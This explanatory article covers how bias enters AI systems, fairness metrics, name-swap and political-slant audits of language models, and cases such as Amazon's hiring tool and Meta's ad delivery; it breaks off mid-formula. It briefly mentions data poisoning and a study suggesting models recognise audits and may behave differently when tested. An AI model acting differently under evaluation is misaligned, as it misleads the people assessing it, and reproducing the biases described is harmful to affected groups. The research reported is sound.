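# Bias and discrimination in AI: distorted training data, skewed design and learning from user feedback

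## What counts as a biased output, and where does bias enter?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic skew in its outputs for or against a group of people or a viewpoint. A model that consistently underestimates women's incomes is biased, while one that estimates some people's incomes too high and others' too low, with no pattern, is only inaccurate. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, noting that random errors balance out on average and bias does not.

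Discrimination is narrower than bias. It means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability, or producing worse outcomes that in effect follow the lines of such a trait. US courts recognise both disparate treatment, where someone treats a person less favourably because of the trait, and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group. A lender that rejects applicants from certain postcodes can have a disparate impact even if it never looks at anyone's race.

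Some AI systems make decisions about people, or help others make them, by ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or predicting who will reoffend. When such a system is biased, someone loses an interview or a loan. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly answer questions, and a slanted answer does harm by shaping what the reader believes about a policy or a group. A chatbot can also cause the first kind of harm, since an employer can ask it to screen résumés.

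A skewed output can be accurate and still unfair. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate but would still have reinforced a stereotype. Some people would judge that search against the true figures and others against an equal share, so "unbiased" has no definite meaning until someone states the standard.

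### How a model is made

The two basic sources of bias are the data a model learns from and the choices its developers make when building it. Both are easiest to see by following how a model is made.

A bank that wants to score loan applicants starts by collecting data, probably from its own past applications, which leave out people who never applied. Similar gaps occur in public services. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes Street Bump, a Boston app that detected potholes through the sensors in people's phones. Its data reflected smartphone ownership, which was higher in the richer parts of the city.

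Each record also needs a label, the answer that the model will learn to predict, such as "repaid" or "hired". Some labels record opinions rather than facts. If an employer labels past staff as good or bad based on their managers' reviews, the labels will reflect any prejudices the managers had.

Choosing the target, the quantity the model should predict, is a design decision. Nobody can measure "creditworthiness" or "a good employee" directly, so the designer picks a stand-in, such as sales closed for job performance or arrests for crime. Barocas and colleagues consider this choice especially critical. A distorted target always affects the predictions, while a distorted input column may not.

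Next, during training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, usually on average over everybody. Errors on a small group barely move that average, so an overall error rate of 5% can hide a much higher one for a minority. The program also can't distinguish a pattern worth learning, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from a stereotype. Deleting the column for race or sex does little good, because the remaining columns together usually reveal it. *Classification*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of browsing history. A single visit to the website Pinterest barely indicates a person's sex, but many such weak hints together reveal it rather well.

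A chatbot goes through more stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous body of text that includes stereotypes. Barocas and colleagues saw the effect in translation engines, which also learn from large collections of text. When sentences about occupations were translated from English into Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns, and back again, the engines chose pronouns that matched gender stereotypes. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international expert report, developers increasingly rely on this stage to improve models' abilities.

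Developers also use post-training to set how a chatbot discusses contested subjects. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also reward traits they have written down themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several that the company used, including answering so that no one could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Developers also place a set of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Rewriting these instructions requires no retraining, and Anthropic found that it can change the answers substantially.

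A model that did well in testing can still go wrong in deployment if people use it for a different purpose. Suresh and Guttag mention risk scores that developers built to predict future crime but that courts then used to help decide the length of sentences.

Finally, many systems learn from use. A search engine records which results people click and treats the clicks as evidence of relevance. But people click the top result partly because it is at the top, so the engine's ranking helps produce the evidence that supports it. In a feedback loop like this, the system's outputs shape the data from which it, or its successor, later learns. Either source of bias can start a loop, and the effects of a design choice can then appear in later data as if they were facts about the world.

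"Corrupted" data can mean two things. Usually it means a distorted record of the past. For example, managers hired unfairly, or police recorded offences in some districts and overlooked them in others, and the files accurately preserve the results. This is historical bias, and a search for tampering would not detect it. The term can also refer to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately inserts or alters training examples to change how the model behaves.

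Finding the source of a bias matters because different sources need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women to the training data, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women tries the same remedy, collecting many more records of women. His model does not improve because its labels are human ratings, and the new ratings are as biased against women as the old ones.

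### Four measures of fairness

For systems that accept or refuse people, researchers have defined fairness mathematically. In an invented example, a bank's model gives every applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and the bank lends to those with 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 32 |
| Would default | 50 | 68 |
| Score 80%, accepted | 50 (40 would repay, 10 default) | 20 (16 would repay, 4 default) |
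| Score 20%, refused | 50 (10 would repay, 40 default) | 80 (16 would repay, 64 default) |

In the formulas, P(x | y) means the share of y for whom x is true.

**Demographic parity** holds when each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B)

Here the rates are 50% for group A and 20% for group B, so the model fails. Group B's rate is two fifths of group A's, and Schwartz and colleagues note that US hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

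Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this measure seriously flawed, and the table shows why. The bank could reach parity by picking 30 of group B's refused applicants at random, of whom about 6 would repay and 24 would default. Both groups would then have 50 loans, but with 10 defaults in group A and 28 in group B, whose track record would be worse than before. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would also fail the measure, because it would accept 50 people from one group and 32 from the other.

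**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, looks only at qualified people:

P(accepted | would repay, A) = P(accepted | would repay, B)

In group A, the bank accepts 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay, or 80%. In group B, it accepts 16 of 32, or 50%. An applicant who would repay is therefore much less likely to get a loan if they are from group B.

**Equalized odds** requires equal opportunity and adds the same condition for people whom the bank accepts wrongly:

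P(accepted | would default, A) = P(accepted | would default, B)

The rates are 10 out of 50 (20%) and 4 out of 68 (about 6%). The model fails again, because it is more lenient towards group A among bad risks as well as good ones.

**Calibration** starts from the score and asks whether it corresponds to the same real frequency in each group. For every score s:

P(would repay | score s, A) = P(would repay | score s, B) = s

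The model is perfectly calibrated, because the share of people who would repay matches the score in both groups. Of those with a score of 80%, 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B would repay. Of those with a score of 20%, 10 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 80 in group B would repay.

So one set of decisions passes one test and fails three. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that such conflicts are the rule. A score that passes the calibration test can also still be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a case in which black and white applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants live in zip codes with more defaults. A lender that scored people by zip code alone would be calibrated for both groups, but it would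 turn away reliable black borrowers because more of their neighbours default.

The table includes people who were refused loans but would have repaid them. A real bank can't identify these people because it learns the outcome only of loans it made, which is known as the problem of selective labels. Small groups also make these rates unstable. If only ten people in a group would repay, changing one decision about them moves the equal-opportunity rate by ten percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that auditors who compare one number with a fixed threshold raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

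### The name-swap test

The four measures compare groups of different people, who may differ in ways that matter. A name-swap test avoids this by sending the same application twice, changing only the name or some other marker of group. Economists devised it to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones with distinctively Black names.

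Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, with the same education, work history, age and sex within each pair. Each model played a hiring manager and replied "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time. The gap is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points, so only pairs with split answers affect it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black name did in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 points.

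None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by margins of up to 3.01 points that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from the older generation.

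The answer also depends on what the tester measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This looks like the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for sex, but the two studies share only some of their models, and Keita and colleagues changed more than names. Their male versions also had words like "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". Where the effect of name, title and pronouns alone was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap.

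*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that even a name alone rarely indicates just one attribute, and Keita and colleagues note that it can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, go further and doubt many of the audits' verdicts. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons held up after statistical correction, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised undisguised audits, so a finding of no bias may partly reflect how they behave when tested.

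### Testing for political slant

Early tests of chatbots' politics often used multiple-choice questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which places respondents on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models across 300 variations of the test. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format.

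A paired-question test applies the idea behind the name swap to politics. The tester makes the same request from two opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans', and compares the answers. Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A grading model checks whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the chatbot refused. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95%, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader was itself a Claude model, which could have biased the scores. When Anthropic checked it against GPT-5, the two agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness.

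OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applies a different standard. The company wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative, and had a model grade each answer against written rules of objectivity. The rules penalise, among other things, stating political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal questions. A chatbot that eagerly echoed both angry liberals and angry conservatives could do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, because its answers match, but both answers would break OpenAI's rule against amplifying the user's slant.

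A chatbot can also be one-sided by declining to answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) reports a test using pairs of legally equivalent international disputes that differ only in the countries involved. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of the scenario for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs; no other model did so in more than 2.8%.

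## How do distorted records produce a biased model?

A training program picks the rule that best fits its records, so records that misdescribe a group can produce a rule that works badly for its actual members. With historical bias, the damage depends on whether the records omit people or describe them wrongly.

### Missing people

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, calculated how much distortion it takes to mislead such a program. They imagine two groups, A and B, with the same share of qualified people, where only the records of the disadvantaged group B are inaccurate. In an example with 5,400 people in group A and 1,800 in group B, even the best possible rule is wrong about one person in three, because no information predicts perfectly who is qualified. In group B, the rule accepts 900 people, 600 of them qualified, and rejects 900, 300 of them qualified.

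Now suppose that two thirds of B's qualified people never enter the record, perhaps because they had better options elsewhere, while all of B's unqualified people are recorded.

| Group B | Qualified, in reality | Unqualified, in reality | Qualified, on record | Unqualified, on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best rule accepts | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| The best rule rejects | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

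The program chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the record. The best rule now appears to make 400, because it accepts 300 unqualified people and rejects 100 qualified ones. Rejecting everyone in group B appears to make only 300, one for each qualified person still on record, so the program does that. Among the actual members of group B, rejecting everyone makes 900 errors and the best rule makes only 600. Group A is unaffected, and the program still accepts 2,700 of its members, 1,800 of them qualified.

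The program switches abruptly from the best rule to rejecting everyone in B once more than half of B's qualified people are missing. If 40% were missing, the best rule would still accept 360 qualified people and 300 unqualified ones, so the program would keep it. The threshold depends on how well the available information predicts who is qualified. If the best rule were wrong about only one person in ten, more than eight ninths of B's qualified people would have to be missing before the program rejected the whole group. Blum and Stangl also proved that requiring equal opportunity during training would restore the best rule in this example.

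The effect also depends on who is missing. If two thirds of group B were missing, regardless of whether they were qualified, the people accepted by the best rule would include 200 who were qualified and 100 who were not, so the program would still accept them. But Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data. In real datasets, a group that is simply underrepresented still suffers, because the program sees too few examples to learn what its members or their belongings look like. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of audits, cites a finding that software recognises household items substantially more accurately when they come from high-income homes.

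### Wrong labels and unequal measurement

Labels that reflect raters' prejudices can do more damage than leaving people out of the record, because each wrong label removes a qualified person and adds an apparently unqualified one. In the example above, the program would reject all of group B if raters mislabelled more than a quarter of its qualified people, but more than half of them would have to be left out to produce the same result.

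The distortion can also enter before anyone rates anything, when an institution or instrument measures one group differently from another. Blum and Stangl mention offences that different groups commit at similar rates but for which arrest rates differ greatly. A model trained on arrests to forecast crime learns to predict where police make arrests. Similarly, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) note in *Gender Shades* that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so photographs of darker faces may contain less usable detail.

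A dataset can include groups in equal numbers and still record them differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dataset whose makers included as many Indian, Asian and African faces as Caucasian ones. Other researchers later noticed that the Indian and Asian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame.

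### Stand-ins for the group

The obvious precaution is to delete the column that records group membership, and this might succeed in the worked example. Suppose the same signs indicate a qualified person in both groups, and nothing else in the record hints at group membership. The program would then have to apply one rule to everybody, and group A's accurate records would outweigh group B's distorted ones. Of the people the best rule accepts, 2,000 would be recorded as qualified and 1,200 as unqualified, so the program would accept them all.

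Real records, though, usually reveal the group. If the distorted record makes members of group B look unqualified, a model can better match that record by treating anything more common in group B as a sign that someone is unqualified. The model can learn this connection from the data without anyone programming it.

The best-known case is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which rated candidates from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on the accounts of five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. Those résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

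By 2015, Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating applicants for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills, which were common across applicants, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

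Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they would treat other terms neutrally. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and produced almost random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. It later kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and a new team tried again with a focus on diversity.

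Dastin's account details what the tool penalised but gives no figure for the size of the penalty. It also does not specify what the models had to predict, which makes the cause of the bias harder to identify. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, assumes that the tool looked for résumés resembling those in its training data. In that case, the shortage of women in the data would have been enough to cause the bias, even if no manager had ever turned a woman down unfairly. If the models learned from past hiring decisions instead, the managers' prejudices may also have contributed.

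### The Gender Shades audit

Scarcity is also the usual explanation for what Buolamwini and Gebru found in software that classifies faces as male or female. They first examined two existing test sets and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin, so a product could fail on most darker-skinned women and still score well on either. They then built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

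| Error rate (%) | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits and the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one else.

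All three companies responded quickly, releasing new versions by August 2018. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

Microsoft achieved its improvement by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is good evidence that the old data were at fault, although outsiders can't check it because the vendors did not disclose their training data. It is also unclear exactly what the old data lacked. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes the causes as poorly understood and cites an analysis in which skin type itself had a minimal effect.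 Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that skin type might not be the direct cause, since darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting one's gender that were rare in the training data.

Large gaps remain in recognising a particular person, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. In NIST's tests of commercial systems, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, the best performer as of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. A ratio between two such narrow groups is noisy, and cameras and labelling errors may differ between countries. Still, across the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as frequent for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

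Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from training data. Systems developed in the West do better on Caucasian faces, and systems developed in East Asia do better on East Asian faces, which suggests that the data is a cause. But in some experiments, models trained on balanced data still performed unequally across groups, and sometimes a less balanced dataset produced fairer results.

British police have the same problem. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the Police National Database for faces. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, at one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, rising to 9.9% for black women. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy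 commissioner of the ICO, the UK's data regulator, called this "historical bias in the algorithm", but error rates alone can't show where a bias came from. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

### Dialect and age in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the way a person writes can be a proxy for race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model short texts, such as tweets, in either African American English or standard American English, and asked about the person who had written them, without mentioning race. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning. For example,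 bad dreams "be feelin too real" in one text and "feel too real" in the other.

The adjectives came from a series of surveys of Americans' stereotypes, beginning in 1933. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked the same model openly about African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the hidden associations agreed best with the 1933 survey's results and were on average even more negative.

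The associations also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect less often with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist or economist, and more often with jobs such as cook or guard. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that non-standard writing in general could not explain the pattern. The inference that the stereotypes came from the training text is a natural one, because people hold these stereotypes and probably express them in what they write.

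The contrast between open and hidden stereotypes was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Their top adjectives were all positive for African Americans and all negative for the dialect. This training had apparently removed negative stereotypes from the models' explicit descriptions of African Americans but not from their associations with the dialect.

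GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results describe models that are now several generations old. The newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring test no longer favoured White names, but that is weak evidence about dialect, because a distinctively Black name signals race fairly openly and Hofmann and colleagues found the prejudice where the signal was hidden. The 2026 salary experiment by Keita and colleagues is more informative, even though it concerned sex rather than race, because the wording of the résumés contributed to the salary gap as well as names, titles and pronouns.

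Age is a useful test case because official statistics are available for comparison. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women appeared younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 male and female names, according to Nature Asia. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it evaluated the résumés, it ranked the women as less qualified, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*.

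That headline slightly overstates the evidence. Online media and ChatGPT's résumés show the same tilt, which is consistent with the model having absorbed it from the internet but doesn't prove that the pictures were the cause. Not every writing task shows a clear tilt, either. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, a study of letters for aspiring orthopaedic surgeons, found no significant difference between letters for men and women in length or broad measures of language. It did find subtle differences in some types of words, which may or may not matter to readers.

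### When a model exaggerates its data

A model can also end up more skewed than the data it learned from. Zhao and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify what was happening in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the model labelled only 16% of the cooks as men in new photographs from the same collection.

This can happen whenever a model has to give one answer per picture. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the photographs don't show clearly whether the cook is a man or a woman. The model makes the fewest errors on those by always answering "woman", which is right two times out of three. If it gets all the clear pictures right, men make up 33% of its answers in the clear half and none in the unclear half. That comes to about 16% overall, even though a third of the cooks are men.

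Blum and Stangl's example works the same way. With two thirds of group B's qualified people missing from the records, 300 of the group's 1,200 remaining people (25%) are qualified, and the program accepts no one from the group.

A model doesn't always exaggerate a tilt in its data, however. If the photographs are clear, it doesn't have to guess. If it reports a probability, such as a 67% chance that the cook is a woman, it preserves the original proportions. It also preserves them on average if it picks its answers at random according to those probabilities. A tilt in the data can even have no effect on the program's decisions. When only 40% of group B's qualified people are missing from the record, the group's recorded share of qualified people drops from 50% to 37.5%, but the program accepts the same people it would have accepted with a complete record.

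Image generators also follow different patterns. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares US hospital executives with images from three generators, using 100 images per job from each.

| Share of men (%) | Real hospitals | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73.2 | 100 | 96 | 68 |
| Chief financial officer | 65.2 | 100 | 84 | 42 |
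| Chief medical officer | 85.7 | 100 | 91 | 53 |
| Chief nursing officer | 9.4 | 46 | 7 | 38 |

Midjourney leaned towards the real majority in every job, though only slightly for nursing officers. DALL-E drew too many men even as nursing officers, most of whom are women in the real hospitals, so it wasn't simply exaggerating majorities. Imagen was closer to an even split between men and women than the real hospitals were in all four jobs, possibly because its developer had adjusted it. The comparison is with real hospitals, not the training images, so it can't separate what the generators added from what was already in their data.

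### Does a model only mirror reality?

The census, an independent check, shows no such age gap, so this bias can't be defended as a reflection of the world, as biased outputs often are. Delecourt, who co-wrote the study, told Walsh, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the pattern was a "statistical distortion of reality".

The defence is harder to dismiss when there is no census, because Group B's damaged record, with 300 qualified people out of 1,200, looks exactly like an accurate record of a group in which only a quarter of the people are qualified. Blum and Stangl assume that the groups are equal and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings. If the assumption is false, a correction based on it will create errors. Testing the assumption requires evidence from outside the record, such as surveys of offending to compare with arrests, or the later careers of people whom an employer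 turned down.

Sometimes the record is accurate. Decades of unequal pay can leave one group with less savings and a higher actual default rate, and better data can't settle whether a lender should act on that difference.

But even an accurate record may not support the predictions a model makes from it. As far as anyone has reported, Amazon's ten years of résumés accurately recorded who had applied, and most applicants were men. An employer can't infer from this whether the captain of a women's chess club can write software.

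## How do design choices create bias by themselves?

A model can discriminate even when its training data are accurate and leave nobody out, because its developers also decide what it should predict and what counts as a good result. Most developers don't intend to disadvantage anyone, unlike a developer who deliberately tunes a chatbot's politics.

### A health programme that predicted costs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079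 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because less was spent on their care, on average $1,801 a year less than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or to fit appointments around work and children. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to Black patients' lower trust in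 the health system and to doctors' misperceptions of them. The claims recorded the spending correctly, but spending was a poor measure of who was ill.

The usual checks compare a model's predictions with the target it was built to predict, so they could not reveal the problem. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model was therefore well calibrated on cost for both groups, and its accuracy in predicting cost made it biased on health.

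To find out how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. They again left out race and changed only the label from model to model. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
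| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Switching from predicting costs to predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified. The model became better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding those with high costs.

The larger change given in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers started with the original product's selection and kept replacing the healthiest White patients who had just qualified with sicker Black patients who had just missed out, until the two were equally ill. The result indicates how large the gap in health was, and none of the retrained models came close to 46.5%.

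Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

Predicting costs was a defensible choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten such products by how accurately they predicted costs. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so predicting avoidable costs would arguably have served even the goal of saving money better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers replaced the cost label with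 an index of cost and health, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Who gets to see a job ad

Advertising platforms face a similar choice about what to maximise. An employer pays to show an ad to a broad audience, and software selects who in that audience sees it. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested this with an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it, because competition among advertisers makes young women more expensive to reach. Software that seeks the most cost-effective audience will then favour men, even if it has been given no information about who is suited to science.

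The Facebook part of the experiment covered 191 countries. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click cost around 12 cents for either sex, with clicks from women costing a small fraction of a cent more. Such a small difference can matter because a cost-minimising system buys the cheaper views first for as long as it can get them, rather than dividing its spending in proportion to prices.

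Platforms also predict who will respond to each ad. When a space becomes available on someone's screen, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. It ranks them by this formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. It can skew delivery even when it is accurate. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job ad, and the platform correctly predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 5 cents, every man sees the job ad and no woman does, even though women would have clicked two-thirds as often as men.

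Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought hundreds of Facebook ads to measure both effects. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the price of reaching women affected who saw each ad. Ads with very low budgets went to audiences that were more than 55% male, and ads with high budgets went to audiences that were less than 45% male.

They then held the budget constant and advertised eleven kinds of job to the same target audience at the same time. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The content of the ads, rather than competition from other advertisers, must have caused these differences, since all the ads faced the same rivals for the same people.

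The skew was there from the start, before many people could have reacted, which suggests that users' clicks had not caused it. The researchers then made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while a computer could still read the image. When they offered these ads to all US users, the masculine versions went to audiences about 60% male and the feminine ones to audiences about 45% male. Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would be interested.

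These were the researchers' own ads, so the percentages don't describe job ads in general. But Global Witness, a campaign group, found a similar pattern with real vacancies. It reported that 96% of the people who saw its ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw its ad for nursery nurses were women.

Meta defends its ad delivery by saying that it shows people the ads most likely to interest them. Some skew might be legitimate if fewer women than men are qualified for a job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) took differences in qualifications into account and still found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender more than those differences could justify, while LinkedIn's was not. This is good evidence that a platform can deliver job ads without such a skew, though it doesn't show which part of Facebook's design was responsible.

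### The cases against Meta

By 2019, Facebook had agreed in a settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. The experiments showed that this was not enough, because the platform's own software could skew the audience of an ad that the advertiser had aimed at everyone.

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over how it delivered housing ads and settled the case. According to the US Department of Justice, Meta stopped offering one of its audience-building tools for housing ads, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, and built a corrective system called the Variance Reduction System. Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026.

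The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For sex, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's actual share| + |women's eligible share − women's actual share|)

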